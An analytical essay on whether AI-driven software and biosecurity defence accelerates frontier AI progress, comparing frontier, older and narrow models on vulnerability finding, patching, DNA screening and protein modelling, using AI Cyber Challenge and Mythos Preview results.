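More generally, the days gained per year equal 365 × ((1 + *x*)^*a* − 1), where *x* is the proportional increase in the budget and *a* measures how strongly progress responds to money. The square root corresponds to *a* = 0.5, which is only one possible assumption.

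| How progress responds to money | 2% larger budget | 10% larger budget |
|---|---|---|
| Weakly (*a* = 0.25) | 1.8 days a year | 8.8 days a year |
| Square root (*a* = 0.5) | 3.6 days a year | 17.8 days a year |
| In proportion (*a* = 1) | 7.3 days a year | 36.5 days a year |

The result depends most on *x*, the increase in the budget that wouldn't have happened without defence. Moving from the weakest response in the table to the strongest multiplies the result by about four, but *x* could be several times larger or smaller than 2%. If free scanning uses more research money than security sales bring in, *x* is negative and defence slows progress.

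Adding even 2% to a developer's research budget takes a lot of new sales. For an imaginary developer that spends $20 billion a year on research, 2% is $400 million. If a quarter of each payment goes to research, the developer needs $1.6 billion a year in sales it wouldn't otherwise have made. If half of its security customers would have bought the model for other reasons, it needs $3.2 billion a year in security sales.

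The pledges are easier to judge against the same hypothetical budget. If $100 million in credits led to $100 million a year in new sales, $25 million of that would go to research, and progress would speed up by five or six hours a year. A billion dollars a year in new sales would speed it up by a little over two days. These figures leave out investors, who might respond to fast growth in security sales by investing far more money than the sales provide.

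They also apply to a single developer. If a developer accounts for a quarter of all progress at the frontier and its rivals don't change their plans, a four-day gain for that developer moves the field forward by about one day. The gain for the field could be larger if rivals raise their budgets to keep up, and smaller if the new customers have moved from one developer to another.

### The dispute over small contributions

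People in AI safety had already argued in early 2023 about how much such small gains matter in the case of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare a model's answers, and training makes the kinds of answer they prefer more likely. The safety researcher Paul Christiano had worked on the method at OpenAI because he saw it as a first step towards making AI systems do what people want. RLHF also made those systems more useful, and therefore easier to sell. Defensive work on a general model can have the same side effect.

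In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), Christiano argued that RLHF research had done little to speed up AI progress. Training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well, so RLHF added little revenue at the time. As RLHF became more valuable, it became more certain that someone else would have developed it. He thought safety research generally contributed a small part of total incidental progress, because safety researchers were few, weren't trying to speed up AI and worked in a field where extra effort brought diminishing returns. He guessed that his own work from 2017 to 2020 had sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent and brought powerful AI perhaps a few days closer.

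A critic in the comments thought ChatGPT, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF, had set off a race between Google and Microsoft and had done as much for AI progress as about $10 billion of investment, mostly because of RLHF. Christiano replied that the free and convenient chat window mattered more. He thought people had underestimated how good language models already were and would have found out by the release of GPT-4 at the latest.

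Christiano and the critic disagreed less than it first seemed. The critic put total AI investment at $200–500 billion a year, so $10 billion was an increase of 2–5%. Christiano accepted that this was plausible. He guessed that such an increase would bring AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of what people can) one to two weeks closer, or less than a week closer if it lasted only a year. He expected that AGI would have been delayed by one to four weeks if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT. The critic, however, thought the $10 billion would have three to five times the effect of ordinary AI investment, because more of it would go directly towards AGI.

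These were informal guesses, but they are similar in size to the worked estimate, in which a 2–5% increase yields four to nine days a year. ChatGPT is also a useful comparison for defence because much of its effect came through publicity. When a company reports that its model has found thousands of unknown flaws, investors and rival developers may react as they did to ChatGPT, whether or not anyone pays for the scans.

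Conjecture, an AI safety company, replied to Christiano in *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), doubting that someone else would soon have done the same work. It argued that few people did machine-learning research at the frontier, and that before ChatGPT they faced little commercial pressure, so an idea that seemed obvious to one researcher might have remained unused for years. For example, it said that for years only a small circle around the text game AI Dungeon knew about prompting a model to reason step by step. Christiano disagreed, arguing that the technique spread once models were good enough to benefit from it and that any delay had almost no effect.

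Conjecture also objected that any team could use this argument to excuse its work. If fifty research teams each make progress 0.2% faster, every team can truthfully call its contribution tiny, but together they make progress 10% faster, which adds more than a month of progress each year. Christiano could answer that he had estimated the effect of all safety research combined and found that small too, but someone who has looked only at a single project can't give that answer.

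Conjecture wanted a higher standard of evidence for any work that advances AI capabilities, because money and prestige make such work easy to rationalise. In the discussion under *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, a researcher who had worked on alignment at DeepMind replied that this didn't match their experience, and that many safety researchers probably felt social pressure to avoid capabilities work. Either way, Conjecture's warning applies to a company that sells security tools, because it earns more if people agree that the tools' side effects are negligible.

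### Do small gains grow over time?

Conjecture also argued that a small early gain becomes a large one later. In its example, a discovery attracts an extra $2 billion of investment, which grows by 20% a year to about $12.4 billion after ten years.

The DeepMind researcher answered that this growth doesn't bring AGI any closer than a simple count of days would suggest. Suppose capability grows exponentially, doubling every year. A project that raises it by 1% today brings every later milestone forward by log₂(1.01) ≈ 0.0144 years, or about five days. The capability gap between the two paths keeps widening, but the time gap stays at five days because the field would have taken that long to make the same 1% gain. Conjecture replied that its graph was only meant to remind people that effects compound, and that nobody understood progress well enough to model it properly.

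Another commenter suggested that growth might be faster than exponential, which could happen if better AI increasingly speeds up AI research. If d*C*/d*t* = *kC*², capability becomes infinite at a finite date. A 1% gain made ten years before that date brings it forward by about 36 days, while the same gain made one year before brings it forward by less than four. The earlier gain matters more only because the field was moving more slowly then and would have taken 36 days to make it anyway. In both models, a project brings progress forward by the time other people would have needed to do the same thing.

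That assumes the speed of progress depends only on current capability. Christiano thought it also depended on things that take time however capable AI is, such as building chips, training people and turning models into products. In a comment under Conjecture's post, he called it plausible that making AI look a year more advanced now would bring the timeline forward by only half a year. That would reduce the four days in the worked estimate to two, and the 18 days to nine.

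He also thought the later time was worth more, because safety research is more useful when researchers can study systems close to the dangerous ones. If later years are twice as valuable, the world breaks even when it loses a year now and gets half a year back later. He still thought faster progress had probably become harmful on balance around the time of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, though less harmful than it would be if none of the time came back.

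The claim that faster progress now is offset by slower progress later is open to doubt. A researcher at AI Impacts, a group that studies how technologies progress, replied that preliminary work on past technologies had found no sign that a large advance slowed later progress. The work was unpublished, used limited data and no rigorous statistics, and dealt mostly with technologies that were improving exponentially. Still, it was the only evidence in the exchange that came from measuring past progress.

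### From a research team to a leading developer

Christiano's argument was about a small group of safety researchers, and much of it doesn't apply to a company that trains frontier models. OpenAI and Anthropic employ a substantial share of the people at the frontier, and they are trying to advance general capabilities. In another comment, Christiano put the harm from accelerating AI at 1–10% of the value of safety work, with a best guess closer to 1%. One reason for the low figure was that AI research accounts for less than 30% of what brings advanced AI closer, with the rest coming from better chips, experience with products and a larger trained workforce. A leading developer that builds a security business contributes to those as well, because it earns money for chips, learns how customers use its models and trains more staff.

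Two parts of the argument apply better to a large company than the rest do. Extra spending brings diminishing returns for a large company as it does for a small team, and the square root in the worked estimate already accounts for this. A developer can also argue that its security customers would have gone elsewhere. Anthropic and OpenAI both sell frontier models to defenders, so if one stopped, many customers would move to the other and total spending on AI might hardly change.

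If others would have done the defensive work anyway, it adds less protection as well as less spillover into general capabilities. One of Christiano's critics made the same point about RLHF, arguing that if others would have invented it anyway, Christiano's work on it had made no difference, good or bad. Christiano answered that the main effect of most work in science and engineering is to make things happen sooner.

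The developer's reply also fails when every company uses it. Suppose four equally large developers account for all progress at the frontier, and each enlarges its research budget by 2% through defensive sales to new customers. Each brings general AI forward by less than a day a year, but together they bring it forward by almost four days. A bank deciding whether to scan its own code can ignore an effect this small, but a government that subsidises AI defence for a whole country cannot treat each purchase separately, because its decision determines whether thousands of organisations become customers at once.

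## Which software-security tasks need a frontier model?

A bank that can secure its code with an older or open-weight model pays less to frontier AI companies and gives them less reason to build stronger models. But securing software involves several tasks, and such a model may be good enough for only some of them.

### What each task demands

In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Stanislav Fort divides AI security into stages that make very different demands on a model, and he objects to treating it as a single skill. Fort is the founder and chief scientist of AISLE, which sells an AI system for finding and fixing software flaws.

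Scanning means searching a codebase, which may contain hundreds of thousands of files, for functions (blocks of code that each do one job) that deserve a closer look. Fast, cheap models suit this task, since a model that costs a hundredth as much can read a hundred times more code for the same money. Detecting a flaw means identifying what is wrong with a suspicious function. Some flaws are textbook errors that appear many times in any model's training data, while others depend on a chain of arithmetic across several lines.

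Ruling out false alarms is hard because models that search for flaws tend to report some even when there are none. A model has to trace where data goes and account for the possibility that odd-looking code is safe. Sometimes ordinary software can confirm that a flaw is real by running the program on an input that makes it crash.

To write a patch, a model has to find the cause of the problem, which may be far from the place where the program crashes, and fix it without changing anything else. Ordinary software can do part of the checking by running the same two kinds of test used to grade the patching exercises. Those tests won't detect changes to behaviour that nobody thought to test.

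### The AI Cyber Challenge

The most thorough test of these tasks is the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition that DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, ran from 2023 to 2025. Seven of 42 teams reached the final, which ended in August 2025. Each finalist built a system that had to find and patch flaws without human help for about 143 hours. Each team had $50,000 in model credits and $85,000 for cloud computing.

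In *SoK*, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) examined the teams' code and the organisers' records to find out what had decided the result. Zhang was on the winning team, and other contributors came from rival teams and the organisers. The scored part of the final contained 63 flaws in 24 open-source projects. The organisers had written most of these flaws by hand, basing them on old ones, so that the models couldn't have seen them in training.

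To learn how hard the flaws were to find, Zhang and colleagues first ran ordinary fuzzing, with no language model, for up to six hours on each entry point. It found 34 of the 63 flaws, including 30 of the 40 in C programs but only 4 of the 23 in Java programs. Many of the Java programs expect input in a strict format, and a fuzzer's random changes usually break that format before the input reaches the flaw.

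Language models were more useful for the flaws that fuzzing missed. Together, the finalists found 22 of those 29. In 15 of the 22 cases, the organisers had given the systems a list of recent code changes that contained the flaw, which narrowed the search. The models could also work out from the source code what a valid PDF or spreadsheet looked like and produce one. They failed on flaws that required computing several steps of encryption exactly, because small errors added up.

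To test patching, Zhang and colleagues gave a minimal agent each flaw's crash report and the input that caused the crash. The agent ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older model by the final. For 57 flaws, it wrote a patch that compiled, passed the project's tests and stopped the crash. Two experts read these patches and rejected 26 (46%), leaving 31 correct. Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, did slightly better on the same model, with 33 correct patches and 20 wrong ones.

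The wrong patches often treated the symptom without fixing the cause. For example, agents would stop an infinite loop by capping the number of repetitions. In an image library, one patch stopped the crash but gave pixels at the edge of the picture the wrong colour.

Zhang and colleagues concluded that a system that reliably ran only ordinary fuzzing and a basic patching agent would have finished in the top three. Few systems were reliable. Team Atlanta won with 392.8 points, almost 80% more than the runner-up, largely because its system kept working throughout. The second- and third-place systems stopped scoring partway through, probably because the compiled files for Wireshark, a network traffic analyser, took up about a terabyte of disk space. Another system ran out of memory and never recovered. Even Team Atlanta's system failed silently on every challenge from one Java project.

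### What the finalists spent

| Team | Score | Spent on models | Spent in total | Correct patches | Total per correct patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 392.8 | $29,400 | $103,300 | 31 | $3,300 |
| Trail of Bits | 219.4 | $21,100 | $39,600 | 19 | $2,100 |
| Theori | 210.7 | $11,500 | $31,800 | 20 | $1,600 |
| Fuzzing Brain | 153.7 | $12,200 | $75,400 | 14 | $5,400 |
| Shellphish | 135.9 | $2,900 | $57,800 | 11 | $5,300 |
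| 42-b3yond-6ug | 105.0 | $1,100 | $39,800 | 3 | $13,300 |
| Lacrosse | 9.6 | $600 | $7,800 | 1 | $7,800 |

The first four columns of figures come from the records that Zhang and colleagues analysed or follow directly from them. The last column is total spending divided by the number of correct patches. That spending also covered finding the flaws, so the result isn't the cost of patching alone.

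Teams that spent more on models finished higher in the final ranking, with only Theori and Fuzzing Brain out of order. Reliability, rather than heavier use of models, may explain much of this pattern, because a system that crashes on the third day stops both spending and scoring.

Trail of Bits, the runner-up, avoided high-end reasoning models. Its engineers split the work into small, well-defined steps that they believed mid-tier models could handle. This is good evidence that defenders can do competitive work without the strongest model. However, frontier companies still received money from this approach. Trail of Bits spent $20,600 on Anthropic's models, slightly more than Team Atlanta's $20,000. About 94% of all the finalists' model spending went to Anthropic and OpenAI.

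Open-weight models were hardly used in the competition. Two teams fine-tuned them, but only Team Atlanta used its own in the final. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the competition's incentives, since fine-tuning was costly and uncertain while credits for commercial models were free. The limited use of open-weight models is therefore weak evidence of how well they would have done.

Patches cost less in the laboratory tests. Claude Code's attempts on all 63 flaws, repeated three times, cost $119.53, or about $3.60 for each of the 33 correct patches. Experts took a week to check the results. If a week of an expert's time costs, hypothetically, $4,000, review adds about $120 to each correct patch, more than thirty times the cost of the model.

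DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* gives a cost of about $152 per successful task. That figure averages several kinds of success, including demonstrating that a flaw exists, so it understates the cost of a correct fix.

The systems also found real flaws that nobody had planted. Zhang and colleagues count 25 in ten projects, and the systems patched 12 of them.

### Project Glasswing and Mythos Preview

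On 7 April 2026, eight months after the final, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing. It withheld the model from the public to give the project's members time to patch important software before attackers had a comparable model.

Anthropic said Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in the operating system OpenBSD for 27 years, and another had been in the video-processing software FFmpeg for 16. The most serious flaw Anthropic showcased was in FreeBSD, another operating system, where for 17 years it had let an attacker on the network take complete control of any machine running a common file-sharing service. Fort, who disputes much of what people concluded from the announcement, accepts that results of this kind are real.

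Large codebases seem to have had the most to gain. In April 2026, Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox, 271 of them found with Mythos Preview.

The biggest measured difference between Mythos Preview and its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, was in exploiting flaws rather than finding or fixing them. Anthropic had written a month earlier that Opus 4.6 was far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. When Anthropic had both models try to turn a set of Firefox flaws into working attacks, Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts and Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times.

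Fort argues that defenders seldom need a complete attack and depend much more on reliable discovery, triage and patching. On that view, most defenders can skip building attacks, the step where Mythos Preview is furthest ahead. But Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) points out that a working attack proves a flaw is real, so requiring one is a powerful way to rule out false alarms. This can also exclude real flaws, since a model may fail to build an attack on them.

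### Cheap models and a showcased flaw

Fort wanted to know how much of Anthropic's showcase depended on Mythos Preview. He gave eight small or cheap models the functions that contained the FreeBSD and OpenBSD flaws, with some background on the surrounding program. The models had no tools and answered in a single response.

All eight models spotted the FreeBSD flaw. One of them, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20b, uses only 3.6 billion parameters at a time and cost $0.11 per million tokens, less than a two-hundredth of Mythos Preview's input price.

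The OpenBSD flaw was much harder because it involves numbers that grow too large for the memory allotted to them. Only GPT-OSS-120b worked out the whole problem, and the prompt contained a hint. Qwen3-32B, the model that Luo and colleagues trained on patching exercises, classified the code as robust.

Soon after the article appeared, a reader tried GPT-OSS-20b on the repaired FreeBSD function, and it still reported a flaw. Fort called this a fair test. On 9 April he published results for more models, most of which he had run three times on each version of the function.

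| Model | Flagged the flawed FreeBSD code | Recognised the repaired code as safe | Grade on the OpenBSD flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120b | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | A+ |
| Qwen3-32B | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | F |
| Codestral 2508 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | D |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | C |
| Kimi K2 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | A− |
| DeepSeek R1 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | B− |

These six models raised a false alarm in 12 of 18 runs on the repaired code. Suppose a codebase has 10,000 functions, ten of which contain a flaw. A model that catches every flaw but also flags two-thirds of the safe functions would report 10 real flaws and 6,660 false ones, so a maintainer would have to read 667 reports, on average, to find each real flaw. The false-alarm rate is probably lower for ordinary code, which looks less suspicious than a function somebody has just repaired. But even at 1%, the model would produce about ten false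 alarms for every real flaw.

Fort answers that the scaffold has to filter out these mistakes, which is why he thinks the system around a model matters more than the model. He also notes that larger models make the same kind of error. He showed more than 25 models a short program that seemed to put a user's text into a database query but actually discarded it. GPT-OSS-20b correctly classified the code as safe, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and every version of GPT-4.1 got it wrong. Fort first ran this test in May 2025, and Opus 4.6 has since passed it.

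Fort concludes that no model is best at every security task, and his tests support that much. GPT-OSS-120b was the only model in the table to do well in every column, yet it failed on the database program, which a smaller model from the same family got right.

### Finding the flaw without being told where it is

The main objection to Fort's test is that he had already done the hard part by giving the models the right function. A commenter in *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* compared this to telling a needle from a single straw when the real job is to find the needle in a haystack. Fort had acknowledged that his test gave an upper bound on what the models would achieve alone, although he wrote that a good scaffold would narrow the search in much the same way. Press coverage was less careful, with The Decoder overstating Fort's claim in its headline, *The myth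 of Claude Mythos crumbles*.

Semgrep, which sells code-scanning software, tested the objection. It gave five models the whole file containing each flaw and ran each model eight times per file, asking it to find the vulnerability. The five included Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then among the strongest publicly available models. None gave a fully correct answer for either flaw. Opus 4.6 missed the OpenBSD flaw all eight times. On the FreeBSD file, it usually named the right function, but only after identifying something else as the flaw.

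Semgrep then showed the models only the relevant function. Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro now recognised the FreeBSD flaw every time, and the best of the other models, Qwen 3.6-plus, did so in seven of eight attempts. The OpenBSD flaw remained difficult, and Opus 4.6 explained it completely only once.

So choosing where to look accounts for much of the difficulty, as the critics said. The public flagships failed too, so the difficulty was not confined to small models. The test also gives some support to Fort's view of scaffolds. Semgrep, which sells conventional software for picking out promising code, found that using such software first worked consistently better than giving a model the whole file.

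AISLE replied with a scanner that chose its own targets. In *System Over Model*, Fort describes a deliberately simple program that sends every part of a codebase to a cheap model, without letting the model run code or plan its own search. He ran it over the whole FreeBSD and OpenBSD kernels (the core of each operating system). He reported that it found the showcased FreeBSD flaw, but doesn't claim it found the harder OpenBSD one.

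An independent rerun by clearbluejar gave a less clear result. *System Over Model, Tested* puts the cost of AISLE's rediscovery with GPT-5.4-nano, a small commercial model, at under $100. The rerun then used the same scanner on about 50 FreeBSD files with two open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20b and Gemma 4 31B. Both seemed to have missed the flaw at first, and only a second run cast doubt on that. A defender who didn't know the flaw was there would have had no reason to run the scanner again.

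Stronger public models did better with some help. In *We reproduced Anthropic's Mythos findings with public models*, Vidoc Security, another security company, used GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 with an open-source coding agent that worked through the code in chunks. It concluded that public models already had the abilities Anthropic had pointed to. In APNIC's *Finding zero days with any model* (2026), a researcher reproduced the OpenBSD flaw with Opus 4.6, steering the model by hand at several points. An expert's time can evidently partly make up for a weaker model, though experts are scarce and expensive.

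In all of these tests, the testers already knew the flaws existed. New discoveries are therefore better evidence, and AISLE has made some. Fort reports in *AISLE matches Anthropic Mythos on FreeBSD zero-days* that FreeBSD published eight security advisories in April 2026, three crediting Anthropic and three crediting AISLE.

The file-transfer program curl offers a second comparison. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, its lead developer, Stenberg (2026), describes a report from someone who had scanned the code with Mythos. Only one flaw in the report was serious enough for the public CVE list, and its severity was low. One explanation was that little remained to be found after years of fuzzing and scans by several other AI tools. That explanation looks weaker now that AISLE has reported six more flaws in curl, all found after the Mythos scan.

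These results are evidence against the idea that only Mythos Preview can find serious flaws in well-tested software. They don't show that small models can do so, because AISLE's commercial system uses a range of models, which Fort says have included Anthropic's. Readers can't tell from a list of flaws which model found each one, how much the search cost or how much human effort went into it. Counting published flaws may also understate Anthropic's results, because developers often keep a flaw secret until they have fixed it.

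AISLE has an interest in the answer, because if a good scaffold matters more than a good model, customers have reason to buy from AISLE rather than wait for access to Mythos. Its technical reports include advertisements for its product, and it has announced that it is joining Cohere, which develops its own language models. Anthropic gains if people believe that defence requires its most expensive model. Tests that other people can repeat, such as Fort's published prompts and the rerun of his scanner, deserve the most weight.

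Mythos may not be a good choice for finding some kinds of flaw. Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* compared models on a flaw common in web applications, where changing a number in a request lets one user see another's records. Mythos came 15th out of 17 set-ups by the share of known flaws it found. An open-weight model found more, with fewer false alarms, at $4.29 a run, and an earlier Claude model found 69% more with the same rate of false alarms. The comparison wasn't quite even, because a language model graded Mythos's answers while a fixed rule graded the others, and Mythos was looking for many kinds of flaw at once. Still, deciding who should be allowed to see a record is a different problem from following arithmetic through an operating system, and there is little reason to expect the same model to be best at both.

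### Older and newer models at writing patches

Researchers can now use the planted flaws from the AI Cyber Challenge to compare models from different years on the same patching tasks. For *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026), members of Team Atlanta, which won the challenge, tested ten combinations of coding agent and model in early 2026. They gave each combination the crash report and the input that caused the crash, then read all 630 resulting patches by hand.

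| Set-up | Correct patches (of 63) | Wrong patches among those that passed automatic checks |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal agent, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 | 46% |
| Claude Code, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 33 | 38% |
| Weakest combination of early 2026 | about 36 | about 40% |
| Best combination of early 2026 | about 45 | about 20% |

The best newer combination of model and coding agent fixed about 12 more flaws than Claude Code did with the older model, and its patches were wrong about half as often. The true gain may be larger, because the 2025 figures pool three runs and the 2026 figures come from one. Changing the model generally made more difference than changing the coding agent, and Opus 4.6 did clearly better than Opus 4.5.

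For a buyer, the newer model's lower error rate may matter more than the extra fixes. An expert had to read 53 of the older model's patches to get 33 correct ones, or about 1.6 patches per fix. If a fifth of the newer model's patches are wrong, the expert reads 1.25 per fix. At the invented wage of $4,000 for a week spent reading 53 patches, the cost of review falls from about $121 to $94 per fix. The newer model could therefore cost about eight times the older one's $3.60 per fix and the buyer would still break even. This gives defenders who pay for human review a good reason to choose a frontier model, even for flaws that an older model can fix.

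However, a better scaffold can reduce errors by a similar amount. In the 2025 final, between 16% and 21% of the patches submitted by Team Atlanta and Trail of Bits were wrong, about the same share as the best combination of 2026. Both teams used models that are now old. They tested each patch against several crash-causing inputs where they could, and had models criticise the patches before submitting them. Shellphish ran a fuzzer on the patched program for five minutes and submitted 11 patches, all correct. The comparison is loose, since the teams could choose which patches to submit and didn't all fix the same flaws.

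Scaffolds can also supply information that a model would otherwise lack. Team Atlanta had a coding agent write 20 patches for a flaw in the web server Nginx, which was part of the competition's semifinal, and only 5 compiled. When the team gave the agent two definitions from elsewhere in the code, 18 out of 20 did. *ATLANTIS* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team then trained a small, specialised model to fetch this sort of context, so that a general model could write better patches.

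*Prism* (2026) reports a larger effect from the scaffold. Its scaffold divides the work among several teams of AI agents, and it fixed 77 of 92 flaws from the AI Cyber Challenge, 27 to 70 percentage points more than the systems it was compared with. Team Atlanta found only small differences between scaffolds, but it compared general coding agents on their default settings, and these all work in much the same way.

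Defenders can also generate several patches and choose between them. When Team Atlanta had a model pick the best of three candidates from different agents, the result usually beat every individual agent. Using more than three candidates brought no reliable benefit. This approach takes about three times as much computing power, but that may be cheaper for a defender than access to a stronger model.

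With all of these methods, someone still needs to read the patches. Team Atlanta analysed 145 wrong patches that had passed every automatic check. The most common fault, found in 55 of them, was a change to what the program normally did. Another 38 suppressed the crash without fixing its cause.

Reported success rates are often too high because they count a flaw as fixed once the crash stops. *PatchBench* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a benchmark, published in September 2026, on which checking only for the crash inflated success rates by a factor of 1.83 on average. A company that claims to fix 55% of flaws by this measure is probably fixing nearer 30%. About one in four successful fixes on the benchmark was a patch the model had memorised. Memorised patches don't help with flaws that nobody has fixed before, so tests on well-known flaws can exaggerate how much any model will help a defender.

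### Methods that need little AI

Fuzzing is the clearest case of a defence that works without a language model. The fuzzing service OSS-Fuzz has found more than 13,000 vulnerabilities in about 1,000 open-source projects, according to *Fixing Security Vulnerabilities with Agentic AI in OSS Fuzz*. Many may remain unpatched, because people usually have to write the fixes. For projects with a backlog of unpatched vulnerabilities, a better tool for finding flaws would mostly add to the backlog, and an older model that drafts patches might help more.

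Other methods prevent flaws from arising. A memory-safe language, such as Rust, Go or Java, stops ordinary code from writing outside the memory set aside for it. The FreeBSD flaw allowed such a write because the program copied network data into a fixed-size space without checking that it would fit. In a memory-safe language, the same mistake would normally halt the operation without giving an attacker control of the machine.

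Memory-safe languages prevent only some flaws. Java is memory-safe, yet the organisers of the AI Cyber Challenge planted 23 flaws in Java projects. Some let an attacker reach files outside the permitted folder, and others sent the program into an endless loop. Rewriting old software is also a huge job, because much of the world's essential code is in C. Translating it takes long, careful programming of the kind that strong models do best. A project to move an operating system to Rust might therefore pay for a lot of frontier-model use at first, but it would leave less to scan and patch afterwards.

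Formal verification goes further. Engineers specify precisely what a program must do, then prove mathematically that the code does it for every possible input. The developers of seL4, a small operating-system kernel, took years to do this for roughly 10,000 lines of C. Few organisations can put that much work into verification, so it has mostly been limited to small, critical pieces of software.

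AI could reduce the work of writing proofs, and it wouldn't have to be a frontier model. A small conventional program checks every step of a proof and rejects it if any step fails. An unreliable older model can therefore make a thousand attempts without the risk that a wrong proof is accepted, although a frontier model would probably complete more of the difficult proofs. Patching has no equivalent check, which is why experts had to read Team Atlanta's 630 patches one by one. But a proof only shows that a program matches the description engineers wrote for it. If they forget to say that pixels at the edge of a picture should keep their colour, a program that changes it can still pass.

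## Which biosecurity tasks can narrow or older models do?

Biosecurity, the protection of people from dangerous pathogens and toxins, depends less on programming than software security does, and more on knowledge of DNA and proteins. A model can learn about DNA and proteins without learning to program, a skill that AI research also needs. Defenders can therefore do much of this work with narrow models, or with software that doesn't use AI. General models are useful mainly for planning research and running the other tools.

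| Task | What does most of the work | What a general model can add | What tends to hold the task up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening DNA orders | Sequence-matching software, sometimes with a protein model | Background checks on doubtful orders | Sellers that don't screen; time for human review |
| Watching wastewater | Sequencing machines and counting software | Help with investigating an alert | How much genetic material the machines read |
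| Predicting and designing proteins | Narrow protein models | Choosing and running the narrow models | Laboratory tests |
| Running a research project | A general model equipped with narrow tools | Reading, planning, coding and interpretation | Laboratory tests, manufacture and trials |

### DNA orders and wastewater

Companies that make DNA to order can check each sequence before producing it. Software compares the order with a list of sequences from dangerous organisms and flags close matches. A reviewer then checks who the customer is and what the DNA is for. Sequence matching of this kind is decades old and runs on ordinary computers.

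Checking DNA orders against a list of dangerous sequences can miss some threats, because two proteins can do the same job with quite different sequences. A narrow protein model may help, because it can estimate a protein's structure and likely function from its sequence. A general model could gather public information about the customer, and an older one is presumably good enough for that. No model can stop an order placed with a company that doesn't screen.

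Wastewater monitoring can reveal an outbreak before many patients have seen a doctor. A laboratory extracts genetic material from sewage and sequences it as many short fragments, which software matches to known pathogens. To find an unknown pathogen, the software can look for fragments that become steadily more common from week to week, a pattern that a spreading virus leaves whatever its sequence. A genome model could also pick out fragments that look unusual, but sewage is full of harmless bacteria and viruses that nobody has catalogued, so many of these alerts would be false.

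The amount of sequencing often matters more than the analysis. Suppose one fragment in ten million comes from a new virus. A machine that reads a million fragments has a chance of 1 − e^(−0.1), or just under 10%, of reading at least one from the virus. If it reads 100 million, it will read ten from the virus on average, and the chance of reading none is about one in 22,000. A stronger model can't make up for too little sequencing, because it can only analyse what the machine has read.

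### How a protein or genome model learns

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in 20 common kinds, so biologists can write it as a string of letters. *AI for Biologists* (2026), a review of biological models, uses the protein model ESM2 to explain the usual training method. The training program hides random letters in known proteins, and the model predicts each one from the letters around it. In the standard version of this method, the penalty for each prediction is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct letter. The penalty is 0.36 when *p* is 0.7 and 3.0 when *p* is 0.05. Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the average penalty, and the model gradually learns which combinations of amino acids tend to occur in nature.

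Researchers can use the same probabilities to judge a mutation. If the model gives the original amino acid a probability of 0.4 and a proposed replacement 0.1, the mutation's score is ln(0.1 / 0.4), or about −1.4. The negative score means the replacement looks less natural than the original. ESM2 can score mutations in proteins that were not in its training data.

Evo 2, a genome model from the nonprofit Arc Institute and its partners, is trained on DNA, which has four letters. According to *Genomic language models could transform medicine but not yet*, it predicts the next letter from the ones before it, much as a chatbot's underlying model predicts the next word. A model trained this way can also write new sequences, one letter at a time.

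Evo 2 learns by predicting DNA letters, which resembles the early training of a general language model, but its data contain no sentences, programs or instructions. It can continue a stretch of DNA, but a user can't ask it to find a bug or plan an experiment. Unlike the patching exercises in software security, predicting DNA letters gives a model no practice at investigating or repairing things, so Evo 2's skill is of no use for coding or AI research.

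The engineering behind a narrow model could still help general models. NVIDIA, the chip company that helped develop Evo 2, reports that the model's design, StripedHyena 2, trains significantly faster than the transformer, the standard design for language models. If that also held for text at the largest scale, a biology project would have made general models cheaper to train. Frontier companies publish too little about their designs for outsiders to tell whether any has borrowed from StripedHyena 2.

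### Computing power

ESM3, a protein model from 2024, has 98 billion parameters. Biohub's *ESM3* puts its training at more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, which its developers believed was the most anyone had used to train a biological model. *C3P* (2026), which presents a model of bacterial gene regulation, compares DNA models using a common rule of thumb that training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. The larger version of Evo 2 has 40 billion parameters, and its developers had 9.3 trillion tokens of DNA, so the rule gives an estimate of 6 × (40 × 10⁹) × (9.3 × 10¹²), or about 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations.

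*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) gives figures for two older general models, OpenAI's GPT-3 and Google's PaLM.

| Model | Kind | Year | Training operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | General | 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| PaLM | General | 2022 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
| ESM3 | Protein | 2024 | More than 1 × 10²⁴ |
| Evo 2 | Genome | 2025 | About 2.2 × 10²⁴ |

Two of the largest biological models therefore took no more computing power than a general model from 2022. Current frontier models take far more, though the companies that build them rarely publish totals. NVIDIA says Evo 2 was trained on 2,048 of its H100 chips, while OpenAI used more than 100,000 chips for GPT-6 Astra. If each of 100,000 chips performed 400 trillion useful operations a second for 90 days, the run would total about 3 × 10²⁶ operations, about 140 times the estimate for Evo 2. The speed and duration are assumptions,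 but other plausible values would still leave a large gap.

Many useful biological models are smaller still. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models, the top protein language models use about ten times as much training compute as specialised models such as AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape. Villalobos and Atanasov, who expanded Epoch AI's records to more than 360 biology models, found that their scale grew rapidly from 2017 to 2021 and notably more slowly afterwards.

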